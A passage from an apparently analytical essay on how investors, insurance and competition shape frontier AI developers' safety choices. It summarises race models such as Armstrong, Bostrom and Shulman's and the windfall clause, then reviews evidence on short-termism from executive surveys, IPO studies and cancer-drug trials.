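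Owners have little reason to buy this insurance voluntarily. If the man with $30,000 in Shavell's example bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of his premium would pay for losses he would never have borne. A company that maximizes its expected profit would buy none.

The insurer also has to know whether the company did the tests. If it can't tell, it has to charge the same premium either way, and a fully insured company has nothing to gain from testing. Shavell imagines an electricity company worth $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. If the insurer can't judge how well the company trains its operators, the company may train them worse than if its own $200 million were at risk. It would still think harder about whether to build the plant, because the premium would reflect the average danger. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently for fear that it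 would make people careless.

When insurers can observe what a company does, they sometimes greatly reduce harm. Trout's best example is American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants, and bases its premiums partly on what it finds. Car insurers ran crash tests before the US government did and lobbied for compulsory airbags. In one study Trout cites, drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer.

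He finds that insurance works best when an insurer covers a few large companies against a catastrophe big enough to threaten the insurer itself. People in the industry told him that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than small ones. Insurers that specialize in one industry do better than general ones, and so do *mutuals*, which are owned by their customers. Evidence on pollution fits this pattern. Insurance seems to have reduced large accidents such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but may have increased small, frequent pollution.

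Insurance has also failed in several ways. Insurers competing for a new market may charge too little. Some cyber insurers have helped customers hire lawyers who kept damaging information out of court, which reduces liability without preventing any harm. This is why Trout prefers strict and clear liability rules, which leave less room for legal manoeuvring. Insurers also do badly when harm takes decades to appear. By the time workers sued over asbestos, some of the companies that had exposed them no longer existed, so nobody could raise those companies' premiums. And insurers can't price a danger they haven't thought of. Many had not considered an attack on the scale of September 11, and afterwards they stopped offering affordable terrorism cover until the US government intervened.

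Trout proposes that governments require a few major frontier AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single mutual insurer. Because the developers would own it together, they would all gain from safety research that none of them would fund alone. He would not let a developer meet the requirement by setting up its own insurer, since no outsider would then have a reason to check its work.

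However, $20 billion of insurance cover would not be enough to make the owners wait in the example. Added to their own $10 billion, it would make them count $30 billion of a $100 billion loss. They would wait at any discount rate below about 6.6%, up from 2%, but at 10% they would still release immediately. Insurance of this size would change the decision only if the disaster were smaller, the tests more effective or the owners unusually patient.

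### Owners who hold shares in everything

Some investors would bear much of the harm even without insurance, because they own shares in the companies that a disaster would damage. A *universal owner* is a pension or index fund that holds a small part of almost every large company. Suppose such a fund owned 1% of the developer in the example and 1% of every other listed company, and half of the $90 billion of outside losses fell on those other companies. The fund would bear 1% of a $55 billion loss, and at a 10% discount rate it would want the developer to wait.

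But the fund's other companies might also gain from using the product. If the product were worth $30 billion to the whole portfolio, the fund would want immediate release despite the larger loss. The fund would not count harm to people who own no shares. Diversification can also make investors more willing to take risks, since a fund with a thousand holdings can absorb the failure of one, while a manager could lose their only job.

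Few universal owners could make a founder-controlled company more cautious even if they wanted to, and the votes on AI at Meta give little sign that they do.

An investor who owns shares in rival developers may also have less reason to want them to race. Google, for example, competes with Anthropic but would profit from its stake if Anthropic got ahead. The best-known evidence that common ownership softens competition comes from American airlines. In 2018, the economists José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that common ownership had raised fares by about 3 to 7%. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone later reanalysed the data and found no sign that it had. They found that differences in the airlines' market shares explained the earlier result.

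Even if the first estimate were right, it would be weak evidence about safety. Companies sometimes compete by offering safer products, as Trout notes, so softer competition could make them less careful about dangers that customers can judge for themselves. It seems more likely to reduce dangers to outsiders, which don't affect sales.

### When the owners' own lives are at risk

Limited liability protects owners' savings but not their lives, so they share the risk from a technology that might kill everyone. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) studies how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth.

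In his first model, using advanced AI for a year raises everyone's consumption by *g* but has a probability *δ* of ending humanity. Let *v* be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 a year on average, and economists typically value a year of life at about $250,000, so *v* is about 6. People should keep using the AI as long as

*g* > *δv*

Jones supposes that AI would produce growth of 10% a year. If the yearly risk is 1%, the right side is 6%, so people should go ahead. As they get richer, their lives become more valuable to them, and they should stop when *v* reaches 10. If the risk is 2%, the right side is 12%, so they should never start. Jones stresses that he made up these two risks to show how the model works.

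How soon people should stop depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. Economists call this the *curvature* of utility and measure it with *γ*. If *γ* is 1, each doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount to her well-being. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so her well-being approaches a ceiling. The table gives Jones's results for a yearly risk of 1%.

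| Curvature (*γ*) | Years of using the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

People should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer if *γ* is 1, but they should stop after less than five years if it is 2. In a second model, Jones compares ordinary growth of 2% a year with AI that would make everyone infinitely rich at once. People with a *γ* of 2 should still refuse AI if the risk of extinction were above 7%, because infinite wealth would make them only about a sixth better off, and ordinary growth would bring some of that gain anyway.

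Jones concludes that rich people should be less willing to gamble than poor people, because an extra dollar helps them less and they have better lives to lose. The next table gives the highest yearly risk of extinction that different people should accept for 10% growth, calculated with his formula for *v*.

| Yearly consumption | If *γ* is 1 | If *γ* is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 1.9% | 4% |
| $40,000 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
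| $400,000 | 1.2% | 0.14% |
| $40 million | 0.8% | 0.0014% |

The table assumes that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, but the owners of a successful technology gain much more than the average person. If the consumption of the woman in the bottom row would grow ten times as fast as everyone else's, she should accept ten times the risk. With *γ* at 1, that is nearly 8%, much more than the average person should accept, and gains a little over twice the average would be enough to cancel the effect of her wealth. With *γ* at 2, it is only 0.014%, which still leaves her over a hundred times more cautious than average. She is already so close to the ceiling that no fortune would justify a one-off risk of death above about 1 in 7,000.

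So the argument that rich owners should be cautious holds despite their larger gains only if extra money loses its value quickly. Jones finds a *γ* of 1 or less unappealing because it implies that people should accept almost any risk of extinction in return for infinite wealth. But both versions measure well-being by consumption, and a founder who wants power, fame or a place in history may not be close to any limit on well-being.

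Unlike extra money, a longer life doesn't lose its value as people get richer. If AI also halved the yearly death rate, the highest one-off risk that people with a *γ* of 2 should accept for 10% growth would rise from 5% to 29%. By the same calculation, the woman with $40 million a year should accept a risk of about 25%, almost all of it for the extra years. Owners who hope to live longer could therefore favour faster deployment even though they have no use for more money.

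Jones treats the risk as fixed, but notes that delay may be better while safety research is still reducing it. His model also assumes that people know the risk. But the developers who move fastest may be those who most underestimate the danger. Trout compares this to the winner's curse at an auction, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. An owner who expects a rival to launch anyway also has much less reason to hold back, since she would give up the gains and still face most of the risk.

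## Theory: competition between funded rivals

A company that would test its product for a year if it were alone may release it at once if it has a rival. In the waiting rule's example, releasing now was worth $7 billion and waiting $8.2 billion. Suppose a rival might take the whole market during the year of tests, leaving the company with nothing. If the chance of that is above about 14%, the company should release now. Its owners might much prefer that both companies wait, but they control only one of them, so they fund an early release.

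A *race model* is a mathematical model in which rivals trade safety against the chance of being first. Economists and philosophers have built several for AI. In all of them, competition can produce more danger than any of the rivals wants, but the models differ on whether the fear of a shared disaster can hold the rivals back.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that later papers still build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

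A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the *enmity* between the teams. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Enmity need not involve hostility. A founder whose company would be worthless if a competitor succeeded first has an *e* close to 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let the leader be ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by choosing less than *s* − *Δ*. Winning that way is worth slightly less than *s* − *Δ* to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower therefore stays behind as long as

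*s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that keeps the follower behind. This level is *Δ*/*e*, or full safety if its lead, *Δ*, is larger than *e*.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. The race is worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the follower. If both had taken every precaution, the leader would still have won, and the race would have been worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the follower. But the leader can't bring this about alone, because if it raised its safety level to 1, the follower could win with a level just under 0.8. The race would then be worth almost 0.8 to the follower, which is more than the 0.5 it would get by taking every precaution and losing.

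Capability includes money, so an investor can change the chance of disaster by changing the gap between the teams. If she backs the follower and halves the leader's margin to 0.1, the chance rises from 60% to 80%, even though the follower still loses. If she backs the leader and widens the margin to 0.3, the chance falls to 40%.

The next table gives the average chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with *μ* set to 1. At this value, a team can gain as much by dropping all its precautions as by going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

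| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race is safest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has an extra reason to cut corners. More teams usually mean more danger, except when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own strength. With *μ* at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

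Each team in this model makes a single choice and can't react to what the others do, so the model can't show whether rivals could learn to hold back together.

### The cancelling argument

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that rivals won't slow down, however bad the potential disaster, if it would hit all of them equally.

In his model, two rivals decide when to deploy a powerful AI that only one of them can deploy first. Using the symbols of the waiting rule, let *V* be the AI's value if it works, *p* the probability of disaster, and *L* what the disaster would cost each rival. Let *I* be the cost of deploying and *f* the share of the value that goes to the follower. Deploying first is worth

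(1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)*V* − *pL* − *I*

and following is worth

*f*(1 − *p*)*V* − *pL*

The expected loss from the disaster, *pL*, is in both lines, so it drops out when a rival compares them. Deploying first is better if

(1 − 2*f*)(1 − *p*)*V* > *I*

Suppose the AI costs $10 billion to deploy and would be worth $15 billion to the company that deploys it first, while the follower gets nothing. There is a 10% chance of a disaster that would wipe out the AI's value and cost each company $100 billion. A company that deploys first expects to lose $6.5 billion and one that follows expects to lose $10 billion, so each tries to be first. If the disaster would cost each company $1 trillion, the expected losses are $96.5 billion and $100 billion, so the advantage of going first is still $3.5 billion.

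Tan's *suicide region* is the range of values at which companies deploy despite expecting a loss. In the example, it runs from $11 billion to $22 billion for the smaller disaster and from $11 billion to $122 billion for the larger one. A worse disaster widens the region because it lowers the expected return from deployment without making deployment less likely.

The argument assumes that if one company doesn't deploy, the other will. If both waited, neither would lose anything, which is better than losing $6.5 billion. So each company should deploy if it expects its rival to deploy, and wait if it expects its rival to wait. The size of the disaster then matters a great deal, because a company that deploys when its rival would have waited loses $96.5 billion if the disaster is the larger one.

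Tan is aware of this, and points out that the harm a war would cause does deter a nuclear first strike, because a country that holds its fire can expect to survive. He also discusses a 2025 model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the expected harm exceeds the advantage of going first. He answers that their model describes rivals who haven't started racing, while his describes a race already under way. But companies in a race can still change their minds about what their rivals will do. The cancelling argument shows that fear won't stop a company that is certain its rival will go ahead, but not that companies have to be certain. It gives only weak support to Tan's prediction that a smaller accident wouldn't slow AI developers down, because an accident might change what each expects of the others.

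The cancelling also requires the danger to be the same whoever deploys. Suppose an owner thinks her company's AI has a 10% chance of causing the $1 trillion disaster and her rival's has a 12% chance. Going first then lowers her expected loss from disaster by $20 billion, which is twice the cost of deploying, so she would deploy even if the AI were worth nothing. The owners most afraid of a disaster may therefore race the hardest if each believes her own company is more careful than its rivals, though they can't all be right.

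### Racing and pacing

Rivals who can watch and respond to each other may do better. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that care only about profit and choose a speed between zero and one at every moment. Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, which is below one. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. *Racing* means both firms always go at full speed. *Pacing* means they advance together at speed *g*, so safety research keeps up and there is no risk.

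Advancing its technology at full speed adds *α* to a firm's profit growth, and a rival advancing at full speed subtracts a smaller amount, *β*. In the simplest version of the model, the risk of disaster does not depend on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research. In that version, a firm that slows alone to a fraction *g* of full speed loses (1 − *g*)*α* of profit growth. If both firms slow to *g*, each loses only (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because each also gains from its rival's slower progress.

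These two costs determine which outcomes can last. Suppose *α* is 20% a year, *β* is 10% and *g* is one half. Slowing then costs a firm 10% a year if it slows alone and 5% if both firms do.

| Yearly risk of disaster while racing | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing only |
| 5% to 10% | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Pacing only |

In the middle range, both firms would prefer to pace. At a risk of 7% and a discount rate of 12%, pacing is worth about 14 years of current profits to each firm, and racing about 11. Each firm keeps pacing because it expects the other to pace too, and expects that breaking away would start a race.

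Firms keep racing because the danger depends on the more advanced firm. If the firms are level and one slows down alone, it loses profit and removes no risk. A leader can remove the risk by slowing down, but only until its rival catches up and races past the safety line. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, slowing down against such a rival is worth about 1.5% less to the leader than continuing to race. With a difference this small, a leader that also cared a little about harm to outsiders might well slow down.

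Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, and in the simplest version of the model it can rule out racing. At a risk of 7%, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the loss from slowing alone from 10% to 6%, so pacing is the only equilibrium. The result changes if the risk starts at zero and grows in proportion to the leading firm's lead over safety research. If safety research advances at 99% of full speed, for example, racing firms pull ahead of it at only 1% of full speed. The risk then grows very slowly, but the extra profit from racing instead of pacing is just as small. Because the risk and the extra profit shrink together, racing can remain an equilibrium however close *g* gets to one, unless the risk rises steeply with that lead.

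Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can develop a model internally before its rival finds out, it can build a lead that the rival's response won't erase. In the example above, with a risk of 5.5%, pacing fails if firms can hide their progress for more than about a year and a half. At 7%, pacing is still possible if they can hide it for up to six and a half years. Secrecy is therefore most harmful when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the developers would shorten the time before rivals find out.

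This seems to contradict the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information makes a race more dangerous, but their teams choose only once, so they can use the information only to work out how much they would gain by cutting corners. Firms that keep watching each other can also use it to check that a rival is still holding back. Tan expects that monitoring would calm the race while deployment was far off, but that a company seeing its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first.

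Firms that can slow down and speed up again have an easier problem than firms that must stop for good. In an earlier model, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops can't restart. When the risk is high compared with the profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If the firms can't observe each other well, the result is a war of attrition, a contest over who gives up first.

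### The size of the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows that rivals race harder when more of the market's value depends on winning. A bigger market, which investors often cite to justify large bets on AI, doesn't by itself have this effect.

He adds rivals to the model he used for his calculations about pauses. Each of *N* companies chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all the companies. If there is no catastrophe, every company keeps some value, and one also wins a prize. Companies that finish earlier are more likely to win it.

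A company should accept another month of delay if the delay removes enough danger. If one rule set the same pace for every company, the month would have to lower the total hazard by at least the monthly discount rate, *r*. (The total hazard is the sum of the risks in each month.) A company that chooses its own pace requires a reduction of

*Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*q*

where *q* is the prize's share of the industry's total value and *k* measures how much a head start improves a company's odds. The discount rate is multiplied by *N* because each company ignores what a catastrophe would cost the others. The rest of the formula is the gain from taking the prize away from them.

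Gan sets *r* at 0.25% a month, *q* at one half and *k* at 0.075, so a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5. With three companies, the formula gives 8.3% a month, which is 33 times what a common rule would require. Almost all of the 8.3% comes from the prize. The next table gives his results for prizes of different sizes.

| Prize as a share of the industry's value | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
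|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 49% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 95% (the maximum) | 81% |

Doubling both the prize and the value that every company keeps would not change *q* or the speed. In this model, a stock-market boom that raised the value of all AI companies equally would therefore not make them race harder, but one that raised only the leader's value would.

The numbers depend on an assumption about how fast companies race. Gan chose *k* so that three rivals would use half of their computing power on capability, which means the model can't show that real companies respond this strongly to a prize. It also can't be used to determine exactly how much of the danger the prize causes. A common rule would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, and removing the prize's reward for speed would lower it to 12%. But if each company first counted all the harm its own research might do to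 the others, the chance would fall to 33% with the reward still in place, and removing the reward would then lower it by much less. Averaged over the two orders in which these changes could be made, the reward for speed explains 65% of the gap between 75% and 6%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, the reward would explain only 44% of the gap.

Better safety research helps less than one might hope in this model too. When Gan made the research more productive, the companies raced faster, which offset roughly a quarter to a third of the gain.

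### What money changes

In Tan's model, unlike Gan's, a larger market speeds up deployment, because deploying has a fixed cost. Cheap capital has the same effect. If a government grant paid half of the $10 billion cost in the earlier example, an AI would have to be worth only $5.6 billion, instead of $11 billion, for a company to try to be first with it.

Money can also bring in more rivals. In Gan's model, going from two companies to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%, and adding a fourth raises it to 81%. These figures assume that adding a company doesn't change the industry's total danger at a given speed, so the increase comes entirely from faster racing. If each new company brought its own danger, the companies might race more slowly, but the total risk would still rise in every case Gan calculated, up to five companies. A venture fund that creates one more leading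 developer would probably make the race more dangerous, even if that developer were as careful as the others.

The models lead to different conclusions about which competitor should get funding. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a large margin can be safe and still win, so it is best to fund the leader. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leading firm has to let its rival catch up, but it prefers to keep its lead and continue racing if safety research is far behind. An owner who has paid billions for a lead might therefore be the hardest to persuade to give it up.

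Some experimental evidence suggests that the trailing company is more likely to take risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) matched people in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress but added to the player's own risk, and players who fell behind made more of them. Because the risk fell only on the player who took it, the experiment doesn't test how people behave when a disaster would harm both sides.

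Patient owners help less than the waiting rule implied, because an investor with a very long horizon still wants the prize. In Tan's model patience makes no difference. Fudenberg and Koh find that patience favours pacing, because patient firms give more weight to the high risks that come late in a race, though it has no effect if the risk is constant. If every owner in Gan's model stopped discounting the future, the reduction in hazard that a company requires would fall only from 8.3% to 7.5% a month, and by his figures the chance of catastrophe would still be above 66%.

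One cautious owner can't reduce the risk much by acting alone, either. In Gan's model, if one of the three companies slowed to the pace that a common rule would set, the other two would cut the share of computing power they devote to capability from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. This gives a cautious owner a reason to offer to pause if her rivals pause too.

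### The windfall clause

If the gap between winning and losing drives a race, rivals could make it safer by agreeing to share the winnings. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a *windfall clause*, a company's advance promise to donate much of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes, mainly to spread the benefits more fairly. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added the clause to the model in *Racing to the Precipice* and found that it could also prevent disasters.

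Let *t* be the share of the prize that the winner must donate. Let *d* measure how the companies feel about the donations, on the same scale as enmity. If *d* is 0, they value a donated dollar as much as one they keep, and if *d* is 1, they place no value on it. The clause multiplies the enmity between the companies by

(1 − *t*) / (1 − *td*)

In the earlier example with two teams, the lead was 0.2, the enmity was 0.5 and the chance of disaster was 60%. If *d* is 0.25 and the winner must donate half of the prize, the effective enmity falls to 0.29 and the chance of disaster to 30%. If the winner must donate two thirds, the effective enmity falls to 0.2, which equals the lead, so the leader can take every precaution and still win. The race is then worth 0.83 to the leader, up from 0.4, and 0.67 to the follower, up from 0.2. The leader gains despite giving away most of the prize, because without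 the clause it would probably have caused a disaster and won nothing.

Bova and colleagues find that companies have more to gain from joining when the race is more dangerous, for example because more companies are competing. The leader in the example would accept some clause of this kind as long as *d* was below about 0.71.

Investors who want only a financial return might not meet that condition. The clause works only if the losers value what the winner gives away. If *d* is 1, the formula equals 1 whatever the companies promise. The clause then reduces the value of winning and losing in the same proportion, which leaves the reason to race unchanged, so it costs the investors money without making anyone safer.

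Paying the rivals directly would avoid this problem. In Tan's example with the $100 billion disaster, giving the follower a third of the value would be enough to make the companies wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two combined. For the $1 trillion disaster, the follower would need about 48%. In Gan's model, sharing half of the prize equally among the three companies would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

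A company might prefer to stay out while others signed, since it would benefit from their caution and could keep everything if it won. Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only when every competitor has signed. It is harder to make the winner pay, because a company with the most powerful technology in the world might be able to defy a court, and its shareholders would have a great deal of money at stake. Bova and colleagues find that companies that signed before they knew who was ahead would rarely want to cancel the clause once they found out, but the leader would want to weaken it. If the two teams had promised the whole prize, the leader would try to cut its donation to two thirds, the share it needs to give away to win safely.

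## Surveys and company data: do investors make managers short-sighted?

In Stein's model, managers sacrifice later profits to report higher earnings now, and many finance executives say they would do the same. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed about 400 of them and interviewed 20 at length. They e-mailed the survey to 3,174 members of a professional association and handed it out at a conference in New York. About one in ten replied.

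### What executives say they would do

The main results come from executives at 312 publicly traded companies. The survey also covered 46 private companies. The executives imagined that their company was about to miss its quarterly earnings target and said which steps it might take.

| Possible step | Listed companies | Listed technology companies | Private companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance | 80% | 90% | 86% |
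| Delay a new project, at a small loss of value | 55% | 72% | 59% |
| Offer customers incentives to buy more this quarter | 39% | 63% | 43% |
| Change accounting assumptions | 8% | 13% | 14% |

Few executives would change their accounting assumptions, but most would take steps that cost the company money later. One pointed out that auditors can question a company's accounting but not its ordinary business decisions. Executives at the technology companies, about 40 software and biotechnology firms, were especially willing to delay projects and persuade customers to buy early.

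Private companies gave much the same answers, which counts against blaming the stock market. However, about 70% of them said that meeting earnings targets helped them avoid breaking the terms of their loans, compared with 27% of listed companies. Lenders may pressure private companies in the way that shareholders pressure listed ones, although 46 companies are too few to be sure.

The survey also described a project that would return 16% a year to a company whose capital cost 12%. If the project would leave earnings exactly on target, the executives put the chance that their company would go ahead at 80% on average. If it would push earnings 10 cents a share below the target, the average fell to 59%. The 59% is an average of the executives' estimates, although Graham and colleagues describe it as the share of executives who would accept the project. Only 34% of executives put the chance below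 one half if the company would miss its target, compared with 13% if it would meet it.

The average fell further, to 52%, for a company that would miss its target by 50 cents even without the project. A manager who cared only about hitting the target would have no reason to refuse the project in that case. The executives may think that investors care about every cent, as they do in Stein's model, or that a company in trouble should save its money.

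Answers like these show what executives consider normal, but not how often they do it. Graham and colleagues suspect their figures are too low, because people don't like to admit to destroying value. But most of the executives thought they were making the right choice in a market that overreacts to small disappointments, so they may not have been very embarrassed to admit it. The fall from 80% to 59% is more convincing than either number alone, since an executive who exaggerates would probably do so in both cases.

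*Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (2006), by the same economists, claims that companies destroy more value by chasing earnings targets than investors lost in the high-profile frauds of the period. The claim is based on a survey of intentions, which can't establish how much value companies destroy in total.

### Listed and private companies

Company accounts record what managers did, but not why. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) compared listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries, using more than 400,000 yearly records of private companies from 2001 to 2011.

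The private companies invested substantially more, even though a stock market listing gives access to cheaper capital. They also responded about four times as strongly to new opportunities. For example, if better prospects led a private company to raise its investment by 8%, a similar listed company would raise its investment by about 2%.

This comparison uses private companies to estimate how listed ones would behave without pressure from the stock market. Asker and colleagues argue that the owners of a private company often run it themselves and can't easily sell their shares, so they have good reason to care about its long-term value. But companies choose whether to list, and those that do may differ from those that don't in ways their accounts don't show. Managers of listed companies might also invest less simply because they prefer a quiet life.

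To separate these explanations, Asker and colleagues measured how strongly each company's share price reacted to news about its earnings. Listed companies whose prices didn't react were as responsive to opportunities as private ones. The stronger the reaction, the less responsive the listed companies were, while similar private companies behaved no differently. This pattern fits Stein's model, in which managers gain nothing by inflating earnings that investors ignore, but laziness wouldn't produce it. Listed companies were also especially unresponsive if short-term funds held many of their shares.

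This is the best evidence in the survey and company data that pressure from investors changes what managers do. But it concerns investment in general, and the typical private company in the data had a few committed owners. An AI start-up whose venture funds hope to sell their shares within a few years may be under more pressure than those private companies were.

### Innovation after going public

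Researchers can avoid some of the problems of comparing different companies by studying only those that tried to go public. *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compared companies that completed an initial public offering with companies that filed for one and then withdrew.

A simple comparison would still mislead if the weaker companies were the ones that withdrew. Bernstein therefore used movements in the NASDAQ share index while banks were collecting orders from investors. A fall in the index leads some companies to withdraw, but a few bad weeks on the stock market shouldn't affect how inventive a company is years later. As a check, Bernstein looked at index movements outside the order period and found no effect on long-run innovation.

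Going public lowered the quality of a company's patents by about 40%, measured by how often later patents cited them, but didn't change how many patents it produced. In a 2011 draft of the study, the estimated fall was 50%. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013), inventors were about 18% more likely to leave companies that went public, and the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48%. The newly listed companies also hired other inventors and bought innovations from outside.

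Impatient shareholders could have caused the decline, but there are other possible causes. Inventors who become rich when their company lists may leave or work less hard. Managers with cash from the share sale may also find it easier to buy new ideas than to develop them. Whatever the cause, a company whose own research becomes less original doesn't necessarily take longer to get its products to customers. It might even put more effort into selling what it already has.

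The method also measures the effect only for companies whose decision to list depended on a few weeks of share prices. Almost a third of the share sales abandoned between 1985 and 2003 were from 2000, when the dot-com bubble collapsed. A developer that investors are eager to fund in almost any market may respond differently to listing.

### Companies that just meet their targets

If managers cut research to meet earnings targets, companies that barely meet them should have cut more than those that barely miss them. Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, tested this with about 11,000 yearly records from around 1,500 listed American companies between 1990 and 2018. Far more companies slightly beat analysts' profit forecasts than slightly missed them, which itself suggests that managers were trying to meet the forecasts.

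Spending on research and development grew 4.4 percentage points less at companies that just met the forecast than at those that just missed it, and their patenting grew 23 points less over the next four years. There was no clear difference in spending on buildings and equipment, as one would expect from the accounting rules. Companies must subtract research costs from profits immediately but spread the cost of a building over many years, so postponing a building does little for this year's earnings.

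The managers had personal reasons to care about the target. Those who just met it were paid 3.6% more than those who just missed it. They were also 2.8 percentage points less likely to leave the company the following year (the average chance of leaving was 12.3%).

Terry stresses that these differences don't prove causation. Cutting research for some other reason also raises a company's profit, which may put it just above the forecast by accident. Comparisons of companies close to the target are also weak evidence of how the targets affect other companies.

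He therefore built a model of the whole economy in which managers enjoy running large research programmes and would spend more on them than is good for the company. Owners respond by penalizing managers who miss profit targets. This raises a company's value by about 1% on average, even though managers sometimes cut worthwhile research to reach the target. Society loses, because research also helps other companies, and the company that pays for it ignores that benefit. Without the targets, the American economy would grow about 0.05 percentage points faster each year.

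The figure depends on the model. Terry's 2017 draft estimated the loss at 0.1 points a year, about twice the published figure. In the published model, research spending follows sales much more closely than in real data, with a correlation of 0.67 instead of 0.17. But if Terry is right about managers, shareholders benefit from pressuring them and have no financial reason to stop.

### Cancer drugs and long trials

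In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), Budish, Roin and Williams studied an industry in which some products take much longer to test than others. A company that wants to sell a cancer drug in the United States usually has to show that patients live longer with it. A trial can show this quickly in patients with advanced cancer, but it may take ten years or more in patients with early-stage cancer.

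Companies develop far more drugs for late-stage cancer than for early-stage cancer. They could have good reasons, since early cancers may be harder to treat with drugs, or dying patients may be willing to pay more. Leukaemia and lymphoma offer a way to check. *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (American Economic Association, 2015) explains that trials for these blood cancers can use patients' white blood cell counts instead of waiting to see how long they live. Such a stand-in for the result that matters is called a *surrogate endpoint*, and it makes trials short even for patients who are likely to survive for many years.

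Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both the more and the less deadly forms of these blood cancers, but for other cancers it improved mostly in the deadliest forms. According to IFP, an innovation policy think tank, the study found that regulators relied on surrogate endpoints for 92% of drug approvals for blood cancers and 53% for solid tumours, and that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research. Budish and colleagues estimated that getting a drug to market a year sooner increases research spending on it by 7 to 23%.

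Medical Xpress (2015) reports an estimate that people diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost a total of 890,000 years of life because of the missing research. The estimate depends on the assumption that drugs for other early-stage cancers would have been about as easy to discover as those for blood cancers, which is hard to verify.

The companies may not have been short-sighted. A patent usually lasts 20 years from the application, and companies usually apply before trials begin. If a company applies just before a trial, a five-year trial leaves 15 years of protected sales, while a 15-year trial leaves only five. Even a company with a discount rate of zero would therefore prefer the drug with the shorter trial. Williams said that the result did not mean companies were "doing anything wrong". The public sector, which doesn't depend on patents for its income, was more willing to fund the long projects.

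*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* claims to contradict the study. It found that drug companies mostly sponsored trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and that patients with three of the four often live for many years. But these cancers are also among the most common, so they offer large markets. And a company that tests a drug on women with advanced breast cancer is still choosing a short trial, even though most women with breast cancer survive long after diagnosis.

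Budish and colleagues suggest wider use of surrogate endpoints, along with research subsidies and changes to patents. Surrogates bring drugs to patients sooner, but before anyone knows whether the drugs help them live longer. *Surrogate endpoints for oncology drug approvals* (Brooks, Campone and colleagues, 2017) cites an analysis of 54 cancer drug approvals from 2008 to 2012. Two thirds of them relied on surrogates, and after a median of 4.4 years, researchers had shown that only 14% of those drugs, about five, helped patients live longer. Some of the others may also have worked.

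### The sceptics

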